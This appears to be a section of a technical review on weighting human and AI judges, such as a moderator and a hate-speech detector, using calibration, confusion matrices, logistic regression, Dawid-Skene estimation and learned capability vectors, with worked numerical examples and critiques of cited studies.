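Calibrated confidence on each case doesn't solve the problem. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules for answering yes-or-no questions by combining the probabilities given by two or more perfectly calibrated judges. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the *worst* judge, whatever the judges and cases are like. They prove that the only reliable rules are those that always follow the same judge, except when another judge is completely certain.

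A small example shows how a sensible rule can fail. Suppose the detector and the moderator rate 35 posts:

- both give 27 posts a 90% chance of being hateful, and all 27 are hateful;
- both give 2 posts a 40% chance, and both posts are hateful;
- on 6 posts one of them says 90% and the other says 40%, three each way, and all 6 are harmless.

Each judge gives 30 posts a 90% chance of being hateful, and 27 of them are. Each gives another 5 posts a 40% chance, and 2 of them are. Both judges are perfectly calibrated, and each is right on 30 of the 35 posts. But following the more confident judge gets all 6 disputes wrong and only 27 posts right, and so does averaging the two probabilities. The detector's 90% was correct across all the posts it scored that way, but badly wrong for those the moderator put at 40%. Calibration doesn't measure how accurate one judge's probabilities are when combined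 with the other's.

Total certainty is the exception. If a calibrated judge gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, that answer is always right, so nothing the other judge says can change it. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest a cautious arrangement in which one judge makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious errors.

Under the theorem, no rule can guarantee synergy without information about how the judges behave together, but synergy is still possible and need not be rare. In the 35-post example, a platform with labelled past cases would notice that the posts the judges disagree on are always harmless. It could then remove a post only when both judges call it hateful, and it would be right on 33 of 35.

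Systems that achieve synergy have this kind of extra information. The theorem covers rules that see a calibrated probability for every case, as well as rules based only on the judges' overall accuracy. Campagner and colleagues understate it when they reconcile it with their positive results by saying that it applies only to the second kind, while their rules can respond to the details of each case. Peng and colleagues say success is possible if the judges' errors are independent, or if there is data on how their predictions and the correct answers vary together. Nobody can guarantee independence between a human and an AI, so they favour learning from data. Features of the case help for the same reason, as they can show where one judge tends to be right when the other is wrong. The theorem is also compatible with the results of Yáñez and colleagues, who found that confidence on each item let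 weaker humans improve the performance of neuroscience teams, because a rule can work well on one task without being safe on all of them.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Correct answers can be slow and expensive to collect. A scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but must run the experiments to find out whether it was right. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a situation like this, where a person knows their own accuracy and how their answers compare with the AI's, but not how closely the AI's answers follow the truth. The person wants a rule that is never worse on average than their own judgement, for any quality of AI they consider possible, and is sometimes better. Such a rule would guarantee augmentation but not synergy.

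Such a rule exists if the AI's answers have at least some minimum covariance with the truth and its errors are unrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. The rule starts from the person's estimate and adds a small multiple of whatever in the AI's answer the person's own answer did not predict. If the errors may be positively correlated, a guarantee is possible only when

largest possible error covariance < lowest possible covariance of AI and truth × share of noise in the human's answers

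If the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.5 and noise makes up 20% of the variance in the person's answers, the covariance of the two errors must stay below 0.1. This limit falls as the person becomes more accurate, because their answers contain less noise. The exact condition assumes normally distributed errors, though Byun and Wilder extend the result for negative correlation to a broader class of models.

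They then measured how closely people's errors correlated with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation was 0.216 on 43 social science survey experiments, where people and models predicted the size of effects, and 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The ForecastBench figure probably overstates how alike their reasoning is, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, even if they reached their forecasts independently. The mean squared errors of 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the model are also odd, since answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25.

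Prompting the model to disagree had mixed results. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. Asking for contrarian reasoning on the survey experiments moved it from 0.216 to −0.338. This made the model's own predictions less accurate but more useful in combination with the human ones. Combining the two cut the squared error by 6.5% compared with the best use of the human predictions alone, while the cut with the ordinary prompt was under 3%.

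### Are human and AI errors becoming more alike?

Recent studies mostly find that AI models share more errors with each other than with humans. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of three people with an AI on questions in areas such as deceptive alignment and bias. The committees were 62.5% accurate and the AI was 65.3% accurate. Human and model errors correlated at 0.41, while errors from a Sonnet model and a Gemini model correlated at 0.60. Choosing the right answer whenever either the humans or the AI had it would give an accuracy of 78–79%. If their errors had been unrelated, that maximum would have been about 87%.

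The gap was wider in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), where people and four AI models tried to spot synthetic images in legal evidence. Correctness correlated at 0.26–0.34 between humans and models, and at 0.66–0.84 between models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a comparison by Zöller and co-workers on 2,133 written patient cases, in which errors also differed more between physicians and language models than among the models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* warns that such findings hold only for the task, mix of cases, model version and workflow studied.

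*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models. None of these findings directly shows whether models' mistakes are becoming more like people's.

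There is less evidence on whether humans and AI make the same errors, and most of it comes from vision. *LAION-C* (2025) measured error consistency, which is how often two judges are right and wrong on the same images beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Between people and image models it ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on recognising objects from silhouettes. Of these, 34 were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of the 34 were as consistent with people as people were with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 led those four, so some of the strongest models do make human-like mistakes. Overall, though, accuracy was a poor guide to how human-like a model's errors were, and comparing different models at one time gives only weak evidence of a trend.

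The measures can also mislead. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with humans must fall towards zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. Ordinary correlation has a similar problem. Suppose a person is wrong on 10% of cases and an AI on 1%, and the person is wrong on all the cases the AI gets wrong. The correlation is only 0.30, yet the person can't correct any of the AI's mistakes. Correlation can therefore be low or falling even when the human has nothing left to add. Counting how many of the AI's errors the human gets right is more informative. In the AI safety study, that was more than 10 of the model's roughly 35 errors per 100 questions.

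## How can weights be estimated from confidence and past errors?

A platform can use its records to check how accurately its human moderator and AI detector judged past posts whose correct labels it now knows, and weight their judgements accordingly. One method combines a table of the human's past mistakes with the AI's probabilities. Another fits a regression to the confidence of both judges.

### Multiplying the AI's probabilities by the human's error rates

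*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) presents a method for cases where the human gives only a label and the model gives a probability for every label. The method does not rely on human confidence because people find it hard to rate their confidence accurately, and rating it takes time.

First, the platform builds a confusion matrix for the moderator, which is a table of how often she gives each label to posts of each true class. Suppose there are three classes and her past answers look like this:

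| True class | Answers "hateful" | Answers "offensive" | Answers "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Offensive but not hateful | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Harmless | 2% | 8% | 90% |

Next, the platform calibrates the detector, since neural networks tend to be overconfident. Kerrigan and colleagues use temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The platform chooses the T that best fits its labelled cases. Suppose the detector gives a new post a 78% chance of being hateful, 20% of being offensive and 2% of being harmless. With T = 2, these become about 60%, 30% and 10%.

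The moderator calls the post offensive. Bayes' rule now multiplies the calibrated probability of each class by how often she answers "offensive" when that class is correct:

| Class | Detector | Moderator answers "offensive" | Product | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.150 | 38% |
| Offensive | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 60% |
| Harmless | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 2% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the three products, 0.398. The combined answer is "offensive", although the detector favoured "hateful". Without the calibration step, the combined answer would have been "hateful", with 55%, because the detector was overconfident.

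In this method, the moderator's weight varies with her answer. Her answer "offensive" multiplies the odds of offensive against hateful by 0.80/0.25, or 3.2, and her answer "harmless" multiplies the odds of harmless against hateful by 18. With only two classes and the same accuracy p on both, the multiplier would always be p/(1 − p), as in the log-odds rule.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small pictures in ten categories, people were wrong on 4.62% of images, a classifier on 6.10% and the combination on 2.85%. On ImageNet-16H, the noisy photographs described earlier, the figures were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. These classifiers date from the mid-2010s, so the results mainly show what happens when the two judges are about equally good. When the researchers used only the classifier's labels, without its probabilities, the combination no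 longer helped on CIFAR-10H. This fits the earlier result that weighting two votes without confidence amounts to following the better judge.

Multiplying is correct only if the human's answer and the model's probabilities are independent given the true class. Kerrigan and colleagues thought the dependence in their data was fairly weak, but the later estimate for ImageNet-16H was a correlation of about 0.4, which is not negligible. When the assumption fails, the method can still choose the right label, but its probabilities become less reliable. Kerrigan and colleagues report results for the GoogLeNet classifier on the noisiest photographs, with 5,000 labelled cases. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.5 percentage points for the model alone and 8.0 for the combination. Recalibrating the combination reduced the gap to 3.4.

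Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a better model can make this problem worse. Suppose the detector has already extracted everything the post's text can reveal, and the moderator sees only that text. Her answer then adds no information, so the right probabilities are still 60%, 30% and 10%. But the formula changes them to 38%, 60% and 2%, because it counts the same evidence twice.

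Nalisnick and colleagues tried a range of temperatures for a classifier on ImageNet-16H and found that the best-calibrated version never gave the best combination. In a later test with photographs of skin lesions, better calibration improved the combination when a synthetic expert saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position, none of which the model had. The method is therefore safer for a moderator who knows the context of a conversation than for one who sees only the text that a strong detector also reads.

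### Fitting one coefficient per judge

Yáñez and colleagues use logistic regression to find the weights. They turn each judge's answer into a signed confidence, a number whose size is the judge's confidence and whose sign shows which of two options the judge chose. For one human and one model,

score = b₀ + (b_H × x_H) + (b_M × x_M)

probability of the first option = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here x_H and x_M are the signed confidences of the human and the model. Fitting the regression to labelled cases gives the coefficients b_H and b_M and the constant b₀.

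Suppose confidence runs from 0 to 1, the constant is 0, and the fitted coefficients are 2 for the moderator and 3 for the detector. The detector labels a post hateful with a confidence of 0.5, which adds 1.5 to the score. The moderator calls it harmless with a confidence of 0.9, which subtracts 1.8. The total is −0.3, which gives a 43% probability that the post is hateful, so the combined decision follows the moderator. If her confidence had been 0.3, the score would have been 0.9 and the probability 71%.

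A judge's coefficient reflects both their accuracy and how well their confidence tracks it. Because the regression fits all the coefficients together, a judge whose answers largely repeat another's can end up with little weight. Double counting is therefore less of a problem than under Bayes' rule with a fixed confusion matrix. Kerrigan and colleagues also tried a fuller logistic regression on their images, which was slightly more accurate in some cases but needed far more labelled data.

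Yáñez and colleagues first applied their method to ImageNet-16H. On the noisiest pictures, for which they had 7,239 human answers, most of the classifiers were more accurate than the people. Adding a person still improved every team of one or two classifiers.

The neuroscience task described earlier was a harder test, because the language models were clearly better than the experts. It used 100 pairs of abstracts, with the altered versions written by GPT-4. Each of 171 neuroscientists judged three pairs and rated their confidence on a slider. After exclusions, 503 answers remained. For each of the three Llama 2 models, the researchers treated the version with the lower perplexity (the text more probable under that model) as its choice, and the difference in perplexity as its confidence. To predict the answer for each pair, they fitted the regression to the other 99.

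The experts were right on about 70% of their answers. Their accuracy was 63.2% when their confidence was in the bottom third of the slider, 66.5% in the middle third and 81.9% in the top third. Adding an expert improved every team of models. The improvement was statistically significant (P < 0.0001), but the P value is probably too small because the test treats the seven teams as separate observations even though they share members and answers.

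The researchers tried adding a parameter for judges with unreliable confidence to the regression, as well as terms for interactions between judges, but neither improved accuracy. The simple version also beat the Bayesian model of Steyvers and colleagues on the three pairings of an expert with a language model. It ran in seconds, while the Bayesian model would have taken 12 to 13 days.

Since each expert judged only three pairs, the human coefficient describes an average neuroscientist. A platform that employs the same moderator for years could fit a coefficient to her judgements alone. Kerrigan and colleagues also did not distinguish between people in their main tests, which used one randomly chosen person's label for each image, but they got similar results when they fitted the method to individuals.

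### How well calibrated are people and language models?

People's confidence is only a rough guide to their accuracy. They tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have called the hard-easy effect since the 1970s.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in language models. The 11 models tested stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. In one task, they guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the probability that the guess was within a given margin. For a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence followed the true probability much more closely in the five reasoning models (average correlation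 0.94) than in the other six (0.48).

A platform can correct steady overconfidence by treating 88% confidence as 79%, but because of the hard-easy effect, a correction may not work for a different mix of cases. A correction learned from easy posts, where the model is underconfident, would raise the model's confidence and make it even more overconfident on hard posts.

No correction can help if stated confidence never varies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time whether or not they are right. Their stated confidence therefore adds little information for setting weights. There may be better information inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy that stated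 confidence hardly reflected. Adjusting stated confidence to match this signal improved calibration, but doing so requires access to the model's internals.

Some larger models score about as well as one human tester when stating their confidence in their answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. The only human tester, a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

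Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time. A calibrated model can also score worse than this. For example, one that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% would score 0.21. But no calibrated model can expect a score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367, must be badly miscalibrated. It was also one of the newest Google models in the test, so a platform can't assume that an upgrade will improve calibration.

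### How many labelled cases do the methods need?

Kerrigan and colleagues found that ten labelled images could be enough for the combination to beat both judges, which is surprising because the confusion matrix for ImageNet-16H has 256 entries. Ten can be enough because the method starts with a prior, an assumption about the matrix that is then adjusted to fit the data. The prior is that the person is equally accurate on every category and about as accurate as the classifier was on its training data. This was a reasonable guess for those images, but it would be a poor one for the moderator in the example, who is right on 90% of harmless posts and only 70% of hateful ones.

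She needs enough labelled posts of each class, which can take a lot of labelling when one class is rare. If 1% of posts are hateful, 1,000 random posts contain about 10 hateful ones. An estimate that she recognises 70% of hateful posts would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 4 points takes around 130 hateful posts, or 13,000 random ones. The platform could use the detector to find hateful posts faster, but the sample would then leave out the ones the detector misses, which are the posts where her judgement matters most.

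With one human, one model and two options, the regression has only three parameters to estimate. Yáñez and colleagues fitted theirs to roughly 500 answers on 99 pairs of abstracts, though they did not report how few would have been enough.

Both methods also assume that the judges stay the same. If the platform replaces its detector, it can keep the moderator's confusion matrix and refit only the temperature in Kerrigan's method, but the regression needs new coefficients. A new moderator needs her own matrix. An existing moderator's matrix can also go out of date, for instance if she starts seeing the detector's score before she answers and repeats its mistakes.

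### Estimating error rates without the correct answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each judge's error rates when the correct answers are unknown. They developed the method for errors in patient records. It works roughly as follows:

1. Take the majority answer on each case as a provisional truth.
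2. Work out a confusion matrix for each judge as if the provisional answers were correct.
3. Use those matrices and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each answer on each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The data-labelling company Toloka, which offers the method in its software, also describes it as alternating between estimating the true labels and estimating the error matrices.

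It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without any correct answers, but the rates at which judges agree contain the necessary information. Suppose there are two equally common labels and each judge is equally accurate on both. If two independent judges have accuracies p and q, then twice their agreement rate minus one equals (2p − 1)(2q − 1). A 90% detector agrees with each of two 80% moderators on 74% of posts, and the moderators agree with each other on 68%. This gives 0.48 for each pair that includes the detector and 0.36 for the two moderators. For the detector, then,

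(2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64

If it is better than chance, its accuracy must be 90%.

Two judges give only one equation for two unknown accuracies, so a third judge is needed. Kerrigan and colleagues, however, adapted the method to one human and one model. Their version works because the model has already learned from labelled training images, but it needed more human answers than the version that uses correct labels.

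The calculation fails when judges share errors. Suppose a second detector replaces one moderator. Both detectors are right on 80% of posts and make exactly the same mistakes, while the remaining moderator is right on 90%. The detectors always agree with each other, and each agrees with her on 74% of posts. The calculation then gives the detectors an accuracy of 100% and the moderator 74%. The best judge gets the lowest weight because she disagrees with two judges that duplicate each other. The platform could not detect the problem from the answers alone, because the false estimates fit the agreement rates perfectly.

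Real language models are not exact duplicates, but they share enough errors to weaken the method. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For k judges, Kohli estimates the number of independent votes they are worth as

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

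This gives about 2.2 independent votes for the nine models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent votes.

On Kohli's main dataset, Dawid-Skene was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. It beat the majority vote by 0.8 points on a second dataset and made almost no difference on two others. Better weights would not have helped much on the main dataset. Weighting each model by its accuracy, measured against the correct answers, raised accuracy only to 72.2%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

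Shared errors also make the final probabilities too extreme. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independence would imply more than 99.9%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example in which a method that assumes independence assigns a probability near 1 to the wrong label, even though it uses the correct error rates for every judge.

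Asking more judges with the same bias makes this worse. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, consider reviewers who all tend to prefer the longer of two answers. If this bias made the first label wrong, each new reviewer is likely to confirm it, and the researchers prove that a method that assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in the wrong label. Their method instead tracks two explanations for agreement together, that the label is right or that the reviewers share a bias. When another review would not help distinguish between them, the system can request a fresh label or send the case to an arbitrator. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this reduced the combined penalty for errors and checks by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking correctness and bias separately.

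A platform with several AI models and one moderator can protect itself more simply by getting correct labels for some of the posts on which she disagrees with the models. In the example with two identical detectors, she disagrees with them on 26 of 100 posts and is right on 18 of those, so even a modest sample would probably show that Dawid-Skene had ranked the judges in the wrong order.

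## Can a system learn what each judge is good at?

A moderator who has played online games for years may know when an insult is friendly but not know which words are slurs in Brazil. A single accuracy figure or regression coefficient gives her opinion the same weight on both kinds of post. A confusion matrix, the table of her past mistakes, has the same problem because it only shows how often she recognises hateful posts in general.

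Jie calls the confusion matrix a superficial representation of ability for this sort of reason. The paper's example is colour blindness, which affects how well a person recognises images but doesn't correspond to any one category. The matrix also becomes unwieldy when there are many possible answers. With 100 categories, it has 10,000 entries for each judge.

Another option is to train a second model that combines the human's label and the AI's probabilities into one prediction. Nalisnick and colleagues describe this as the obvious approach. Such a model could learn that the moderator is often wrong when she says "harmless" and the detector outputs 80%. But the post isn't one of its inputs, so it can't learn that she is often wrong about posts in Portuguese. The architecture Jie proposed in 2025 uses the case itself, along with a learned description of each judge.

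### How capability vectors work

A capability vector is a list of numbers that represents what a judge is good at. Humans and AI models get vectors of the same length. Jie compares these vectors to the ones recommendation systems use for their customers. A film site, for example, can learn a vector for each viewer from past ratings without anyone deciding beforehand that one number stands for a love of westerns.

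For each new case, the system takes four steps:

1. It looks up the capability vector of every judge on the panel.
2. It turns the case into a vector too, called an embedding. Similar images or posts have similar embeddings.
3. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, reads the judges' vectors together with the embedding and outputs one weight per judge.
4. The system multiplies each judge's scores by that judge's weight and adds them up. The option with the highest total wins.

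This is the same weighted sum as in the first example of the moderator and the detector, except that the weights change from case to case.

The transformer processes all the vectors at once, so a judge's weight can depend on who else is on the panel. Under the log-odds rule, which assumes independent errors, it never does. If two detectors tend to make the same mistakes, each should count for less when both are present, and the transformer could in principle learn this. The order of the judges makes no difference, since swapping two of them only swaps their weights.

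The transformer sets the weights from who the judges are and what the case looks like. It doesn't receive the judges' answers, so it can't adjust the weights when they disagree. A judge's confidence still affects the result, because a confident judge gives a higher score to one option and the system multiplies that score by the weight.

To train the system, the platform needs cases with known correct answers that the judges have also scored. The system converts the totals into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each total and rescales the results to add up to 100%. (The printed formula sums over the judges instead of the options, which must be a slip.) The penalty for a case is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct option. Training makes small changes to every number in the system, including the transformer's parameters and the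 capability vectors, to reduce the average penalty. The system therefore learns what the judges are good at and how to use that information at the same time. Each training step uses a sample of the judges, which should help the system work with different panels.

When a system has many judges, it needs a short capability vector for each one. Suppose a platform has 1,000 moderators and the transformer works with vectors of 768 numbers. Storing a full-length vector for every moderator would take 768,000 numbers. One of Jie's two strategies for reducing this is to give each judge a shorter vector and use a shared table to expand it. With 16 numbers per moderator, that takes about 28,000 numbers, including the shared table. It also forces the system to describe everyone in terms of the same few strengths and weaknesses, so what it learns from one moderator can improve its weights for similar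 moderators.

Capability vectors are harder to inspect than confusion matrices. A manager can see from a confusion matrix that a moderator misses 30% of hateful posts, but the learned numbers in a vector have no labels. Jie also allows people to define the vectors in advance. These would be easier to understand, but someone would have to know which abilities matter.

### An animal expert and a vehicle expert

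Suppose two experts score photographs, and each is confident but wrong outside their own field:

| Photo and judge | Horse | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse photo, animal expert | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Horse photo, vehicle expert | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Truck photo, animal expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Truck photo, vehicle expert | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

No fixed pair of weights that adds up to one gets both photos right. The combination gets the horse right only when the animal expert's weight is above 0.53, and the truck only when that weight is below 0.40.

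Weights that depend on the image solve the problem. With a weight of 0.8 for the animal expert and 0.2 for the vehicle expert, the horse photo scores 0.58 for "horse", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.18 for "truck". With the weights reversed, the truck photo scores 0.64 for "truck" and 0.34 for "horse".

Training can find such weights without anyone telling the system which expert knows about animals. Suppose both weights start at 0.5, so the horse photo scores 0.40 for "horse" and 0.45 for "truck". Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 35% and 37%. Raising the animal expert's weight would mostly add to the "horse" score, and raising the vehicle expert's would mostly add to "truck". Since the correct label is "horse", training raises the animal expert's weight for this photo and lowers the vehicle expert's. Other animal photos have similar embeddings, so their weights shift in the same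 direction, while truck photos push the weights the other way.

In Jie's test with an animal expert and a vehicle expert, accuracy was 81.83% with fixed weights and 97.82% with weights that depended on the image.

The network that sets the weights only has to tell animals from vehicles here, and the experts identify which animal or vehicle it is. Jie makes the same point about a botanist and a zoologist, where the network needs to recognise that a picture shows a plant but not which plant. A fairly weak network can therefore be enough to get the most out of strong judges.

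Moderation is only partly like this. A simple program can tell that a post is in Portuguese and give more weight to a moderator who speaks it. It is much harder to recognise that a post is sarcastic and give more weight to a moderator who is good at spotting sarcasm. A network that could reliably recognise sarcasm would already have much of the moderator's skill.

### Why fixed weights are a strong baseline

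To find out how much the changing weights contribute, Jie compares them with the best constant ones, called global weights. These are a stronger baseline than they may seem, because a judge's influence can vary even when the weight is constant.

Suppose the moderator gives only a yes or no and has a weight of 0.4, while the detector gives probabilities and has a weight of 0.6. If she calls a post harmless and the detector rates it as probably hateful, the combined decision follows the detector when its probability of hate is above 83%, and otherwise follows her. The decision therefore depends on the detector's confidence even though the weights are fixed. Confidence produced synergy in the same way under the log-odds rule.

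This is consistent with the proof by Donahue and colleagues that synergy is impossible if the human's weight never changes. By their measure, the moderator's weight does change, because she has more influence over the posts that confuse the detector.

Jie finds the global weights without any training. The method represents the AI's output as a one-hot vector, which has a one for a single option and zeros for the rest, and adds random noise. It then uses a probability model to find the constant weights that should work best and to predict how accurate the combination will be. This gives a rough benchmark quickly, but it means that the fixed-weight figures in the tests with one model and one expert are calculated from a formula, not measured on images. For example, entering the classifier's stated accuracy of 73.33% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, into the formula gives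 the published fixed-weight results for that dataset.

### One model and one synthetic expert

Most of Jie's tests combine one AI model with one synthetic expert. On CIFAR-10, the expert always recognises some of the ten classes and is less reliable on the others. An expert who knows five classes and is right 70% of the time on the rest is 85% accurate overall. Combining this expert with the AI model using capability vectors gave 98.78% accuracy, compared with 98.53% for fixed weights and 93.88% for learning to defer, which trains a system to choose which judge decides each case.

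Nearly all of the advantage over learning to defer comes from merging. Fixed weights account for 4.65 of the 4.90 percentage points, and weights that change from image to image add only 0.25, or 25 more correct answers on the 10,000 images in the standard CIFAR-10 test set.

The second task was to detect hate speech. With a fair expert, the learned weights were again 0.25 points ahead, but with one of the biased experts they were slightly behind:

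| Test | Learned weights | Fixed weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal expert and vehicle expert | 97.82% | 81.83% | +15.99 |
| CIFAR-10, five expert classes, 70% elsewhere | 98.78% | 98.53% | +0.25 |
| Hate speech, fair expert | 95.88% | 95.63% | +0.25 |
| Hate speech, one biased expert | 94.96% | 95.14% | −0.18 |

On hate speech, the two methods differ by two or three posts in every 1,000, which is too little to recommend either. The result for the biased expert is still disappointing, because if an expert is predictably worse on some posts than on others, a system that adjusts the weights for each post should have a chance to do better than one with constant weights.

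The large gain in the first row and the small ones below it are consistent with the condition Donahue and colleagues derived, that changing the weights helps when the judges' relative strengths differ a lot between cases. An animal expert and a vehicle expert differ as much as two judges can. An image classifier that is good at all ten classes and an expert who is good at five and decent at the rest differ much less, and the classifier's confidence already shows where it needs help.

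On CIFAR-10, fixed weights are more accurate than adaptive ones once the expert's accuracy outside the expert classes reaches 80%. When the expert is nearly as good on every class, adapting the weights can add little accuracy. But that doesn't explain why the transformer does worse than fixed weights, since it could output the same weights for every image. Either training failed to find weights as good as the best constant ones, or the formula for fixed weights predicts too high an accuracy. Testing the constant weights on the same images would show which, and it would be easy because one human and one model leave only one ratio to tune.

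According to the paper's abstract, the architecture beats earlier methods especially when the expert is also capable outside their own field. This may be true when the earlier method is learning to defer. But with such experts, constant weights, which need no training, do better than the architecture on CIFAR-10.

### Are the comparisons fair?

The formula for fixed weights assumes that the expert guesses only among the classes they don't know, but the expert in the experiments guesses among all the classes, including ones they would have recognised.

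This makes the most difference when the expert knows nearly all the classes. If they know nine of the ten, the expert in the formula has only one class left to guess and is always right, which is why the fixed-weight result there is 100.0%. The expert in the experiment guesses among all ten labels when shown the class they don't know, so they are right on only 91% of images. If they know five classes, the expert in the formula is right on 60% of images and the one in the experiment on 55%.

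The published figures for fixed weights in those tests are therefore too favourable, and the learned weights may be further ahead than they appear. The mismatch should matter less when the researcher sets the expert's accuracy on the other classes directly, as in the 70% test. This is because the two experts are then about equally accurate and differ mainly in which wrong answers they give.

On CIFAR-100, another mismatch seems to work in the opposite direction. In the table that varies the expert's accuracy outside the expert classes, the fixed-weight row appears to assume an expert who knows 5 classes, while the other rows use one who knows 10. At 70% accuracy elsewhere, the 5-class expert is right on 71.5% of images and the 10-class expert on 73%. The learned weights are therefore paired with a better expert, so a small lead in that table is weak evidence for the method.

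These problems don't affect the example with the horse and the truck, where no constant weight can work. But they make it hard to trust differences of a fraction of a point, and most of the relevant differences between learned and fixed weights for one human and one model are that small.

A more basic limit is that the experts are synthetic. Outside the classes they know, they make mistakes at random, so a blurry picture is no more likely to mislead them than a clear one. Real people and classifiers both struggle with blurry pictures, and their errors on ImageNet-16H were clearly correlated. A synthetic expert can also label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, far more than a platform could ask of a new moderator.

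### Learning about judges from few answers

The system starts with only an identity number for each judge and learns their capability vector from their answers, so it has no information about a new moderator's abilities until she has judged some labelled posts. Jie argues that the architecture can extend to new judges because it describes everyone's abilities on the same scale. That is plausible if people define the vectors in advance, for example from test scores and languages spoken. If the system learns the vectors from scratch, the platform still has to work out where she falls on that scale.

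One solution is to compare a new judge with types of people the system has already modelled. *L2CU* (2026) learns a set of annotator profiles, each with its own typical pattern of mistakes, and generates additional labels that follow that pattern. It then trains a separate combining model for each profile, for use with people who were not in the training data.

In each of these models, one network extracts features from the image, another encodes the person's label, and a third uses both outputs to assign a probability to every class. Unlike the transformer in Jie's architecture, the third network receives the person's label. It can choose a label that neither judge would have given. For example, if people with a certain profile often call wolves "dogs", it can learn to output "wolf" when such a person says "dog" and the image has certain features. A weighted sum of a single human label and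 the AI's probabilities can't do this, because the highest-scoring label is always either the person's label or the AI's top choice.

Chen, Feng and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding the Essence*, use a similar idea to combine human annotators' answers without an AI judge. They point out that one confusion matrix may not capture everything a person is good at, and they want to avoid needing many labelled cases to estimate it. They therefore learn a small set of typical confusion matrices, called prototypes, and describe each annotator as a mixture of them. For example, a moderator might be a mixture of mostly the prototype for careful annotators and partly the prototype for annotators who call everything offensive.

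With 100 classes and five prototypes, this means the system has to learn only a handful of numbers about each annotator instead of thousands. On 11 real-world datasets, the method's average accuracy was 3% higher than that of existing methods, with gains of up to 15%, and it used over 90% less computation. Because the datasets come from real annotators with gaps in their records, the results are good evidence that sharing information between judges helps, but they don't show how much it helps when one of the judges is an AI.

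A platform could also track much less detail about each judge. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a system in which several people check whether a product belongs in a category. Each vote counts as +1 for "valid" or −1 for "reject", multiplied by a single reliability weight for that person. Everyone starts with the same weight, and the system adjusts each person's weight according to whether they agree with the weighted consensus. Once the AI model for a category passes a quality check, it joins as another assessor, with the same starting weight and update rule. This treats humans and AI alike, as Jie recommends, but a judge's weight is the same for every product.

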